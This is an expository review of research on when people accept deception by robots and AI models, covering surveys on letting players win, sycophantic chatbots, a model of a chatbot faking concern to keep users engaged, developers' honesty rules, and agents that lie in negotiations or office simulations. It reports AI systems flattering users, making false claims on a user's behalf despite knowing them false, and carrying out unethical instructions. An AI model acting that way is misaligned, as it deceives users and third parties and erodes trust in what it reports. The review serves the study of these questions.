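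### The reasons people gave

Enjoyment was the most common argument for letting someone win. Of the 32 people in the text survey who would let the robot deceive the older adult at all during the game, 20 said it would keep the player happy or engaged and 13 said it was only a game. When the player was a child, people also said that winning builds confidence.

A few people said that a robot should adjust to the level of the person it is playing. But a robot can do that without deceiving anyone. Someone who picks the easy setting on a chess program, for example, knows why they are winning. Some of the apparent support for deceptive play may therefore be support for a fair handicap.

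The objections depended on who was playing. For the older adult, some people said that the player should try to win without help or that letting them win served no purpose, and others said that it was patronising. Similarly, people in Lupoli's experiments resented lies based on someone else's guess about what they wanted. For the child, people worried that a child who always wins won't learn to play or to lose gracefully, and may decide that cheating is fine. In the survey about human players, nearly half of those who opposed all deception of the child said that it could harm the child's character.

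Physical danger was the main objection to false praise over pills. Of the 61 people who opposed it outright in the text survey about the robot, 37 mentioned serious harm, including death. Twenty-three of the 61 said that a robot must always tell the truth. Support for this rule doesn't look very stable, because only about 4% of the equivalent group in the video survey said that robots should never lie. About a quarter of the video group objected that the older adult wouldn't learn the task.

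In the swimming lesson, opponents of the robot's lie cited the danger, the damage to the child's trust and the wrongness of lying about equally often. When the teacher was human, only 8% of opponents mentioned fatal consequences and 38% mentioned cruelty or trauma. Participants may have assumed that a human teacher would dive in if something went wrong and doubted that a robot could, but the researchers didn't ask about this.

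The minority who accepted false praise over pills thought it could calm the learner and keep them engaged. There is some evidence that deception can help people train. Melo Cruz and colleagues cite a rehabilitation system that displayed less effort than patients were making, which got them to work harder and improved their results. But that system understated what patients had done, whereas false praise overstates it and could instead persuade someone to stop practising before they are safe.

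### How much of the difference is due to risk

Risk is the most natural explanation for why people rejected lies about pills but were divided about games. Danger was their main objection to the pill lie in all three surveys. In the story about Maria, readers on average rated a robot's lie in a care setting positively, so a medical setting alone doesn't seem to rule out lying. Unlike the pill lie, which creates a danger, the lie in Maria's story avoided the distress the truth would have caused.

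Still, these surveys can't show how much risk matters by itself. Melo Cruz and colleagues warn that the situations differ in other ways and that even the word "game" might have influenced people. The difference between lying and playing badly seems a more serious problem, because some people who rejected false praise over pills may have objected to any false statement by a robot, even a safe one. The child in the pool also discovers the lie at once, while the older adult may never discover it.

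Testing two more situations would help separate the explanations. In one, the robot would call a bad Connect 4 move good, a lie with little risk. In the other, it would secretly give the older adult an easier set of pills to sort, which could create false confidence without a false statement. If people accepted the first and rejected the second, risk would be the better explanation.

Another limitation is that people judged the games without experiencing the deception themselves. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) tested playful deception with a robot that handed something over either normally or deceptively. People found the deceptive version more enjoyable and engaging, and thought the robot slightly more competent, but they also rated it as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. Survey participants mainly allowed deception in games because they expected it to be enjoyable.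 This experiment suggests that they were right about the enjoyment but may have overlooked the loss of trust.

### What language models recommended

In October 2023, Rogers and colleagues gave the same four situations to six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude, Llama 2 and Coral. Newer systems have replaced all six, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The models' answers about the dangerous situations mostly matched people's. The models that answered rejected lies about pills and swimming, except that GPT-3.5 would have allowed a confident robot to lie to a calm child at the pool. Claude declined to give yes-or-no answers about the swimming lesson, and Coral declined to answer anything.

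Most of the models were stricter than people about the games and generally opposed losing on purpose. GPT-3.5 and Claude, for example, argued that deceiving the older adult would be unfair and might insult their abilities. Rogers and colleagues thought this strictness might make robots safer but worried that a robot with so little feel for social situations would put people off.

GPT-4 was the exception, agreeing with the human majority on all but two questions. On those two it was more lenient, recommending that the robot lose on purpose after the child's poor move. People had split 54 to 46 and 52 to 48 on these questions, so GPT-4 sided with nearly half of them. The models' answers are weak evidence in general, because the researchers asked each model about each situation only once.

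Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with current models. In the nearest recent work, *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between an honest and a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. They became more honest when they reasoned first, and less honest as the consequences of honesty got worse. But in the examples the researchers give, the liar gains from the lie, as when someone accepts praise for a colleague's work. The study also has no human answers to the same dilemmas, so it can't show whether newer models are still stricter than people about letting a child win.

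Other studies suggest that models may rely more on rules than people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that models expected people to become more loyal and less concerned with fairness in some relationships, but the models' own decisions stayed closer to fairness. *TactfulToM* (2025) found that leading models understood white lies less well than people did, especially the feelings that motivate them. Neither study tested whether a robot should tell such lies. Models do sometimes defend kind lies, and *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reproduces one model's argument that "compassionate deception" can be justified towards a mother with late-stage dementia.

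Models can also agree with people overall but differ widely from them on particular cases. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, found that GPT-4's ratings of behaviour in scenes with robots correlated strongly with people's. But the models they tested tended to rate the behaviour as more desirable than people did, the opposite of the strictness Rogers and colleagues found in games. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that compared two older ChatGPT models with 940 people. The models' predictions of people's moral ratings correlated highly with the real ones but were clearly off in 52 of 60 situations. A model could therefore rate false praise over pills as less acceptable than deliberately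 losing a game, just as people do, and still be far too strict or too lenient about both.

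## White lies and flattery from AI assistants

When a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak poem, little is at stake except the user's feelings. A polite friend would probably find something nice to say, but researchers have hardly studied whether people want the same courtesy from an AI assistant. No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether people accept white lies from chatbots. The closest paper in subject, *TactfulToM*, tests how well language models understand white lies and states that it does not advocate building systems that tell them.

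The rest of the evidence is indirect. Some researchers have collected people's wishes for AI in general and found that people tend to want truthfulness. Others have let people use different assistants and found that they often prefer one that flatters them.

### What people say they want

*What Do People Actually Want From AI* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 answers that English-speaking online workers in 75 countries had written for an earlier survey, PRISM. The survey asked people to imagine instructing an AI model how to behave and to describe, in two to five sentences, the traits it should always show. A researcher coded each answer for the values it mentioned.

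Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of respondents. Kindness, friendliness and support, grouped as one category, came second with 23%, and 22% asked for politeness. Many also wanted AI to admit when it is uncertain. One wrote, "If you do not know an answer, don't make one up."

This is only limited evidence that people object to white lies. Most people who asked for truth used words such as "factual" or "accurate", and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suspect that many were frustrated with hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes present as fact. Someone who wants correct dates and drug doses may still want to hear that their poem is lovely. The researchers coded honesty as a separate value, and only 9% of respondents mentioned it. The exact percentages are also somewhat uncertain, because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

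A few respondents came closer to the question of white lies. One wrote that although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way", and another wanted it to "create the illusion that it can empathize". Both knowingly asked for pretence, but about the AI's feelings rather than the quality of their own work. Others wanted the truth even if "it hurts", but they were mainly complaining about censorship and political correctness.

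Kindness and truth are usually compatible, so a person could ask for both without contradiction. The survey didn't describe a case in which the two conflict, and its answers averaged only 40 words, so it can't show which value people would give up.

People also say that comfort matters less from a machine than from a friend. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American adults to describe a personal situation on which they wanted advice. Some then rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and others rated the same kinds of support for a conversation with an AI chatbot. People valued understanding and care much more from humans, by 0.77 standard deviations, and also valued recognition of their strengths more from humans, by 0.64. The ratings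 for practical advice did not detectably differ.

### What people choose

The same researchers then asked 500 American adults to discuss a personal situation briefly with three assistants, labelled only as Models A, B and C. One agreed with users and supported their views, which researchers call sycophancy. Another gave several perspectives without taking sides, and the third questioned the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o. Afterwards, participants picked the assistant they would most want to keep talking to.

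The sycophantic assistant was preferred by 54.6% of participants, compared with the third expected by chance. The reported test statistic implies that about 25% and 20% chose the other two, so a large minority preferred an assistant that did not flatter them.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the rest to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. This fits another of the team's experiments, in which 391 people talked to either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant. The sycophantic one scored higher for care and for recognising people's strengths, but not for practical advice. It apparently gave people the kind of support that they say they look for in friends.

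The choice experiment may exaggerate the appeal of flattery. All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, but the researchers put the neutral one's replies through an extra step that removed validating or affirming language. An assistant that never expresses approval could seem colder than a frank friend would. None of the three was built to be both warm and candid, which is what some PRISM respondents seem to have had in mind.

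In a longer experiment, the same team found little sign that flattery loses its appeal with use. Participants who had an assistant discussed their problems with it 12 times over three weeks, often on subjects where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Those with the sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did, and felt more understood as time went on. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the assistant as to friends and family.

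They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Any one user would find it very hard to notice a difference that small, let alone trace it to a chatbot. People who choose a flattering chatbot after a few minutes do so without knowing about such drawbacks.

An earlier experiment found similar approval after conversations about real quarrels. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which *Science* published in March 2026, a team led by Myra Cheng of Stanford had people discuss a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board* (2026) reports 800 participants. Those who talked to a sycophantic assistant became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise, according to Scientific American's *AI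 chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Live Science's *AI for breakup texts* reports that users found the sycophantic replies more trustworthy and were more likely to come back for advice.

### The gap between accuracy and approval

Preferring an agreeable listener for a personal problem is different from preferring one that gets facts wrong. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured both accuracy and approval for the same assistants. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions to produce four versions:

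- The objective assistant put accuracy ahead of agreement but had to stay respectful.
- The soft flatterer supported the user and expressed disagreement very gently.
- The hard flatterer agreed with the user even at the expense of the facts.
- The baseline assistant had no special instructions and behaved as the model normally would.

Naveed and Fain first ran all four through standard tests. The table shows three of the results. For the last column, each model assessed arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a statement that the user had written the work. The figure is the share of comparisons, excluding ties, in which the feedback was more positive with the statement, so 50% would mean that the statement made no difference.

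| Assistant | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after a user kept pressing for a wrong answer | Kinder feedback to the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 64.4% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 79.5% |
| Soft flatterer | 53.6% | 44.7% | 81.1% |
| Hard flatterer | 53.6% | 8.7% | 80.8% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so figures can be compared within each column but not between the two. The four assistants did equally well on neutral questions, which suggests that the instructions had not affected the model's general knowledge, but their results differed greatly under pressure.

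In one study, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions, including whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four assistants. The objective assistant scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the hard flatterer. The objective assistant also scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. Neither flatterer scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

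The baseline already matched users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in three tests where 50% would be neutral, which may have left little room for improvement. If so, a developer gains little by adding flattery but loses approval by removing the usual amount.

In the other study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four assistants and revised their drafts. Their writing improved slightly with all four, by between 0.24 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and the final drafts did not differ detectably in quality between assistants. An AI model graded the emails, which were simple, such as a complaint to a shop about the wrong headphones. Honest criticism might have helped more with harder writing tasks.

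Naveed and Fain's results do not show that people prefer falsehoods. They measured accuracy in tests and approval in policy discussions, where there was often no correct answer, and no participant had to choose between a pleasant error and an unwelcome fact. The instructions also changed the assistants' tone as well as their readiness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective assistant's manner rather than its independence. Its users lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, which alone could have lowered the ratings.

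Tone and accuracy may be hard to separate. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) report that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to endorse users' false beliefs. People who ask only for a friendlier assistant may therefore also get more falsehoods.

### Why flattery is only indirect evidence

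Flattery doesn't have to be a lie. Praise can be deserved, and an assistant that flatters someone by agreeing with their opinion of the four-day week hasn't misstated a fact. It is also often unclear what a language model takes to be true, so even a false compliment may not be a lie.

The clearest sign of something like a white lie is a model giving conflicting assessments of the same thing. The best example is Naveed and Fain's test, where feedback on the same work was kinder when the user claimed to have written it. But the model might just be easy to sway, in which case the kinder assessment is a bias and not a lie.

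Users may also not know they are being flattered. Participants in the *Science* experiment learned only afterwards that the researchers had assigned the assistant's stance and that it was not a real judgment of their conduct. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise gave their three assistants neutral labels. These choices therefore show that people like the effect of flattery, but not whether they would still want it if they knew the praise might be false. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend testing whether disclosing an assistant's style or warning users about the consequences would change their preference.

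Researchers could easily design a more direct test of whether people accept a white lie once they know the truth. Participants would submit a short story, and the same assistant would assess it twice, once for the writer and once for an anonymous reader. The writers would read the kind version first, then the other, and say which they would rather have received.

### How a caring lie can serve the provider

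Flattery may also be good for business. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning from Cheng's team about "perverse incentives", which arise because the feature that causes harm also keeps people engaged. In *Sweet Little Lies*, Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026) use a mathematical model to show how an emotional support chatbot could profit from false concern. The model comes from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of economics about how someone with information can influence someone without it.

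In the model, a chatbot can tell whether a user needs emotional support, but the user can't. The chatbot tells the user that they are in either a bad or a good emotional state, and the user then stays to talk or leaves. The chatbot gets a payoff of 1 whenever the user stays. The user benefits from staying if they need support and from leaving if they don't.

The result depends on two numbers, *p* and *x*. The user needs support with probability *p* and stays only if that probability seems to be at least *x*. Staying when in need gives the user a payoff of 1 − *x*, leaving when not in need gives *x*, and either mistake gives 0.

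Suppose that *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.5. Without any message the user leaves, since 0.3 is below the threshold. The chatbot's best policy is to report distress whenever it is real and also in some cases where it isn't, but not so often that users stop heeding the reports. The highest rate of false reports that still works is

*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x* = 0.3/0.7 × 0.5/0.5 ≈ 0.43.

Of 100 users, 30 need support, and the assistant tells them so. It falsely tells about 43% of the other 70, or 30 people, the same thing. Half of the 60 users who are told they are in distress really are, which just meets the threshold of 0.5, so all 60 stay. Engagement rises from 0 to 0.6.

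The user's expected payoff is 0.35, the same as with no message. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can gain from deception without making the user worse off, but this is true only compared with a silent chatbot. They treat a chatbot that always tells the truth as if it had no effect either, but under their own payoffs, truthful reports would help users because every user could then make the right choice. The table adds results for an always truthful chatbot and for a user who believes everything the chatbot reports, both calculated from the same payoffs.

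| Chatbot's policy | Share of users who stay | User's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 0.35 |
| Always truthful | 0.3 | 0.50 |
| False reports of distress in 43% of cases without it | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Always reports distress, and the user always believes it | 1.0 | 0.15 |

The lies leave the user 0.15 worse off than honesty would, which cancels the whole benefit of the chatbot's knowledge. The last row matters because users in the model know how often the chatbot lies and discount its messages accordingly. Real users don't know this, and a trusting one could do much worse.

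Users who have some idea of their own state are harder to deceive. If a user's own impression is right 75% of the time, the chatbot can report distress falsely in only about 14% of cases and still persuade those who feel fine. It cannot lie successfully to users who know their own state perfectly.

The lie in this model is that a contented person is in distress. It sounds caring, but its purpose is to keep the person talking, so it is neither a white lie nor a prosocial one. The model is purely theoretical and involves no participants, so it provides no evidence about what people accept or how any real chatbot behaves. It does show that a provider can have a motive to feign concern, which the user would find hard to distinguish from real concern. People lied to by other people already tend to doubt the liar's motives when they are unsure the lie benefits them, and they have an additional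 reason for doubt when a company earns money from engagement.

### What developers' rules say

Anthropic rules out white lies by its assistant, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its models, holds Claude to a much higher standard of honesty than ordinary human ethics. For example, many people think it is fine to tell someone you love a gift you dislike, but Claude should not do this, although it may keep its opinion to itself.

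Anthropic's main reason for not wanting Claude to tell white lies is that people need to be able to trust what AI systems tell them as those systems become more capable and influential. Another is that Claude talks to so many people. Unlike a guest's praise for a dull dinner, a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

OpenAI's rule is also strict but allows exceptions. The *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for the models behind ChatGPT, tells the assistant not to mislead users, developers or third parties by default. Its general statement of the rule covers any intentionally untrue statement, though it doesn't single out white lies. It also covers deliberately leaving out something that would materially change the user's understanding, so tactful silence about a serious flaw could break the rule. OpenAI's reason is that AI has to earn people's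 trust. Its *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to this rule.

A user or developer can override OpenAI's rule with an explicit instruction, but not with a hint. ChatGPT might therefore give false praise to someone who tells it to praise a poem whatever its quality, but it should not do so just because someone seems fragile. People mostly tell white lies without being asked to, as when a dinner guest infers from the situation that a compliment is in order.

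An exemption for everyday courtesies would bring the rules closer to human manners. The blogger thezvi supports Anthropic's strict line in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. Elsewhere, thezvi discusses a proposed ban on lying that would exempt statements "generally understood to be pleasantries", and objects that it might still discourage models from writing fiction. The exemption would cover phrases like "I'm glad you asked", which mislead nobody, but it would not settle harder cases such as praise for a bad poem, which comforts the poet only if the poet believes it.

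Since October 2025, OpenAI's rules have included a section on users' ties to other people. It discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and neither users nor developers can override it. If the chatbot in Pahuja and colleagues' model invented distress to prolong a conversation, it would probably break this rule as well as the one against lying.

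Published rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic despite OpenAI's rules. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the baseline assistant, a newer OpenAI model, still gave kinder feedback on work when the user claimed to have written it.

No poll appears to have asked the public about either company's rule. Both rules match what the 49% who asked for truthfulness in the PRISM survey wanted, if those people meant truthfulness where their feelings are involved as well as about facts. But the rules are stricter than the standards people apply to each other, since people often think well of those who tell kind lies. If applied to a care robot, Anthropic's rule would also forbid the lie about Maria's husband, which readers on average approved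 of. Language models that advised against letting people win at Connect 4 were also stricter than many people.

The popularity of sycophantic assistants doesn't show that people would reject these rules, because a ban on lying still permits warmth. Research on human lies also gives some support to OpenAI's exception for explicit instructions, since people judged a liar less harshly when the liar knew their wishes than when the liar was guessing. An assistant that has been told to give praise doesn't have to guess, but the praise may be much less comforting because the user knows they asked for it.

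## Lies told to serve a user's or an employer's goal

Lying to other people may help an assistant manage someone's calendar, shopping or negotiations. For example, it might falsely tell a seller that the user has a better offer elsewhere. Such a lie counts as prosocial because the machine gains nothing by it, but if the user ordered it, it is closer to a selfish lie by the user, told through the machine.

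A machine can also deceive the person it works with to reach a goal they share. A rescue robot might give its human partner a short false explanation because the true one would take too long. This lie is supposed to benefit the partner, whereas the lie told to the seller harms the seller.

### Deception as part of the job

Sarkadi and colleagues asked 424 people in the United States to judge agents that deceive as part of their work. Each participant read five short stories, about a manager's secretary, a company's marketing expert, a client's lawyer, and spokespeople for a large drug company and for a government. The agents were AI systems for 219 participants and humans for the other 205.

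The researchers also varied who was deceived and who benefited. In one version, the agent deceived someone else to benefit the participant, and in another it deceived the participant to benefit someone else. In a control version, both the target and the beneficiary were other people. Participants then gave ratings from 0 to 10.

We might expect people to judge deception less harshly when it benefits them. The table shows how much the ratings differed from those for the control version, after adjusting for traits such as age and religiosity, with standard errors in brackets.

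| Rating | Participant benefits | Participant is the target |
|---|---|---|
| How permissible the deception is | +0.09 (0.23) | −0.27 (0.22) |
| How permissible it is to use the agent's services | +0.07 (0.26) | −0.33 (0.25) |
| Trust in the agent | +0.06 (0.27) | −0.35 (0.25) |
| Willingness to buy the agent's services | −0.04 (0.26) | −0.28 (0.25) |

Benefiting from the deception made almost no difference. A 95% confidence interval shows how large an effect the study could have missed. For permissibility, it is

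0.09 ± 1.97 × 0.23 ≈ −0.36 to 0.54.

People might therefore rate deception about half a point more permissible when they benefit from it, or about a third of a point less. For willingness to buy, the interval runs from −0.55 to 0.47. A large effect is unlikely, but people could still be modestly biased towards their own agent.

Targets gave lower ratings than beneficiaries on all four measures, by 0.24 to 0.41 points, but the regression table doesn't test this difference directly. If the standard errors are similar to those in the table, the gap could be due to chance, but the real difference in permissibility could also be as large as about 0.8 points. These figures average over human and AI agents, so they can't show whether benefiting from the deception matters more when the deceiver is a machine.

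The regression coefficients and the sample's averages together imply fairly high ratings, about 7 out of 10, for permissibility, trust and willingness to buy. The AI agents' permissibility ratings were within 0.02 points of the human agents'. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the agents as doing their duty, since a marketing expert's job is to increase sales.

That approval may not extend to lies. In the example story printed in the paper, a marketing machine never gives false information. It exploits most people's mistaken belief that a quarter is more than a third to make an offer look like better value than a competitor's. Someone who tolerates this kind of deception in advertising might still object to a machine that states a false price. The customer also gets nothing out of the deception, so it is well-meant only towards the company.

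The sample is another weakness. Sarkadi and colleagues recruited 810 people and kept only the 424 who finished the survey and passed its attention checks. Those who remained leaned religious and conservative, averaging about 6.5 on scales from 0 to 10.

The paper's regression table does not support some of its statements about who accepts deception. According to the text, conservatives trusted deceivers more, and people with more education and income were more accepting of deceptive AI. In the table, only religiosity and self-rated social status are significantly associated with permissibility, trust or willingness to buy, while politics, education and income are not.

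Participants who were more religious found the deception more permissible but, oddly, also assigned more responsibility for it to the beneficiary, the deceiver and the AI's maker. Some participants may have preferred the high end of every scale, including the one for religiosity, which would explain this result and partly explain the high approval ratings.

Participants assigned the beneficiary 0.53 points less responsibility when the deceiver was an AI (interval 0.16 to 0.91). In the AI version, participants also answered questions about the machine's developers, so they may have shifted some of the blame to the developers.

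### Instructing an agent to negotiate

People may be stricter about a machine in a story than about one that works for them. In three online studies, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked Americans to rate 17 negotiation tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). In the first two studies, some participants imagined programming an AI agent and others imagined negotiating for themselves. In the third, everyone programmed an agent. The table gives the average ratings. In the third study, participants gave these ratings before any negotiation took place.

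| Type of tactic | Study 1 (741 people) | Study 2 (173 people) | Study 3 (190 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough bargaining, such as a very high opening demand | 5.18 | 5.23 | 4.96 |
| Withholding information | 5.09 | 5.12 | 5.19 |
| Positive emotion, such as sympathy | 4.87 | 5.14 | 5.23 |
| Misrepresentation | 3.69 | 3.54 | 3.77 |
| Negative emotion, such as strategic anger | 3.40 | 3.20 | 3.72 |

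People readily authorised withholding information, such as their real bottom line. Their average rating for misrepresentation, which includes denying true information that weakens one's position, was slightly below the midpoint of 4, so they were lukewarm about lies but didn't reject them outright.

Mell and colleagues combine misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion into one measure of deception. They leave out positive emotion, a group of tactics that people rated at about 5. But one of those tactics is to give the opponent the impression that the agent cares about their welfare, which is also deceptive if the agent doesn't care.

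In the first study, people who imagined programming an agent endorsed deception more than those who imagined negotiating directly (4.17 against 3.86). The gap in the second study was similar (4.00 against 3.74) but not statistically significant. The gap was largest among inexperienced negotiators, because experienced ones were fairly willing to deceive in person too. De Melo and colleagues had earlier found that people treated others more fairly when acting through a machine, so the effect of delegation may depend on what people are delegating.

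The third study tested whether a tough negotiation would change the instructions people gave their agents. Participants programmed an agent, spent up to ten minutes negotiating with another agent over how to divide 20 items, and could then revise their instructions. They believed the other agent belonged to another participant. Some of these opponents made fair offers throughout, while others began by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly. None of the opponents lied or withheld information.

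Endorsement of deception rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after people faced a tough opponent and fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after they faced a fair one. The two changes differed significantly, but the rise alone was not significant, so the clearest evidence that toughness made people more willing to deceive depends partly on the fall in the other group. Whether the opponent was polite or rude made no reliable difference.

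*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018), an earlier report of the experiment, gives separate results for misrepresentation. Endorsement rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after a tough opponent and fell from 3.96 to 3.84 after a fair one. The group that met tough opponents happened to start lower, so part of its rise may be a return towards the average. Exclusions also left 110 people in that group and 80 in the other, which makes the two less comparable.

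These people were authorising deception for their own gain, so their answers are better evidence of how much deception they would use a machine for than of what they think is right. In USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020), Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, predicts that as people use agents to do their bidding, the bidding may become "a little less ethical".

### Lies that nobody ordered

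A user can benefit from a lie without ordering it. People delegated more cheating to machines when they could avoid giving explicit instructions, for instance by setting a general goal, according to *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*. This was an early version of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a *Nature* paper by Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025). The *Nature* paper also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. The project included 13 studies and more than 8,000 participants, according to Disabled World's *AI Delegation Increases Dishonest Behavior in People* (2025). It examined cheating for gain, so it provides little evidence about well-meant lies.

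Recent AI agents tell lies with kinder purposes, even when users have given them only a general goal. Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, simulated an office in which AI agents divide up a project for four employees. One employee, Alice, has messaged a colleague in confidence that she won't work with Bob because of repeated harassment and sexist comments. Her agent can read the messages, but its instructions forbid it to reveal them. When the other agents ask why Alice wants the task that doesn't involve Bob, her agent can lie, reveal the secret, refuse to explain or give up the task. Another employee, Carol, has the same secret, and her agent faces the same choice.

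The main test covered 140 agents that represented Alice or Carol and ran on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Of these, 135 tried to keep their user away from Bob. Forty-one made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task, and 66 more misled people by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did neither, and most of them declined to explain.

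Twenty of the 41 agents that made false claims had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and most of those then found reasons to dismiss that doubt. In a related test, an explicit instruction never to lie on the user's behalf didn't reduce false claims; 30 of 100 agents made them with the instruction, and 28 did without it.

One variation was closer to an everyday excuse. A colleague asked whether Alice was free at 4pm, and Bob soon proposed a meeting at the same time. Alice's agent could accept the colleague's request and tell Bob it was a fixed commitment. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 in at most 2. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, the agents usually offered to move the colleague's meeting, so they evidently weren't treating it as fixed.

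Taraz and colleagues tested one invented situation and did not ask the public about it. They suggest that users might disapprove of such methods, because an agent's statements affect how colleagues see its user's abilities and commitments. Alice's case would make a good survey question. Many people would probably sympathise with the lie's purpose, but Alice never asked for it and might have preferred a refusal to explain.

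Existing surveys about personal agents cover related questions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. Participants often wanted an agent to do much of the work while a person kept some involvement, oversight or final authority. People with that preference would presumably want a say before an agent invented an excuse, although the survey measured attitudes to automation and trust rather than to lying.

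People also want agents to be discreet. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 169 participants to judge messages that shared private information, such as a friend's recent trauma. Participants were less tolerant of names and other identifying details when an AI agent shared the information than when a person did.

However, telling agents to be discreet can make them less honest. In the office simulation, 71% of agents revealed their user's wish to avoid Bob when they had no instructions about confidentiality. The standard instruction reduced this to 29%, and a stricter one to 1%. But the share of agents that deceived nobody also fell, from 38% without an instruction to about 20% with either one. Users who ask for confidentiality may therefore get more lies unless they also make clear that the agent may refuse to answer.

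### How the agent looks to the person it may deceive

All the participants in the negotiation studies were instructing an agent or thinking about their own tactics. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 290 Americans instead talked with AI agents whose goals partly conflicted with their own. Two of the five scenarios were job negotiations. The other three came from AI-LieDar, a collection of situations in which an agent has reasons both to lie and to tell the truth.

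In one scenario, a customer who wants a cheap laptop asks a shop's AI agent whether a mid-range model will do. The agent has information that it will, but its goal is to sell a more expensive one. In another, an airport agent representing a health organisation has a motive to play down travel restrictions so that people don't panic. In the third, an agent conceals a mismatch in professional interests to help people make connections. The health agent's motive is the closest to that of a well-meant lie, since playing down the restrictions is supposed to protect the public from alarm.

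Some participants could see parts of the agent's reasoning during the conversation. In the laptop scenario, this made the agent seem less truthful to them, although an AI model that scored the transcripts rated it more truthful. The same disagreement appeared in one of the other two AI-LieDar scenarios, but it is unclear which because the paper's main text and appendix label them differently. A likely explanation is that the reasoning revealed the agent's motive for misleading people, which made them suspicious even of accurate answers.

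The evidence for this is thin. Each scenario had about 58 participants spread over five versions of the agent, so only about 12 people per scenario met the version that hid its reasoning. The statistical method estimates the direction and relative strength of effects but doesn't test their significance. Cohen and colleagues also measured how truthful the agent seemed, not whether people would accept its behaviour. A traveller could recognise that an agent was playing down an outbreak and still think it was right to do so.

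### AI teammates that lie for the good of the team

When one teammate lies to another to help the team, the person deceived is supposed to benefit too. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people to imagine two teammates searching a building for victims after an earthquake. One group of 49 considered misleading a human teammate, a second group of 50 judged a robot that misled its human teammate, and a third group of 48 considered misleading a robot. Only the second group provides direct evidence about machines that deceive people.

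The teammates in the study could mislead each other in three ways:

- **A false report.** One teammate says that an area has already been searched and is clear, so that the other will go elsewhere.
- **A false explanation.** Rubble in several places forces one teammate to take a roundabout route. When asked why, he or she says that a single door is blocked, which is untrue but quicker to explain.
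- **A blocked path.** One teammate needs to get through a locked door and has no key. Blocking the other's path forces that person to open the door, but also to take a longer route.

These situations come from real planning algorithms, in which a robot keeps a model of what its human partner believes. To explain a plan, the robot normally adds true facts to that model until the plan makes sense to the human. If its designers no longer require the facts to be true, the robot may find a shorter explanation that works just as well. It can therefore lie with no malicious goal, because it is looking for the most efficient message.

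People were split between supporting and opposing the false report. The split was similar whether the deceiver was a human or a robot, and whether or not the teammate was likely to find out. People were more receptive to the false explanation, and about 60% supported it when the target was a robot. The positive response disappeared if the teammate was likely to find out later, except when the target was a robot.

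Views on the blocked path depended more on who was involved. People were ambivalent about a human doing this to another human and more supportive of a robot doing it to a human, and about 60% supported doing it to a robot. Across all the questions, however, answers about robots misleading humans were almost identical to answers about humans misleading humans.

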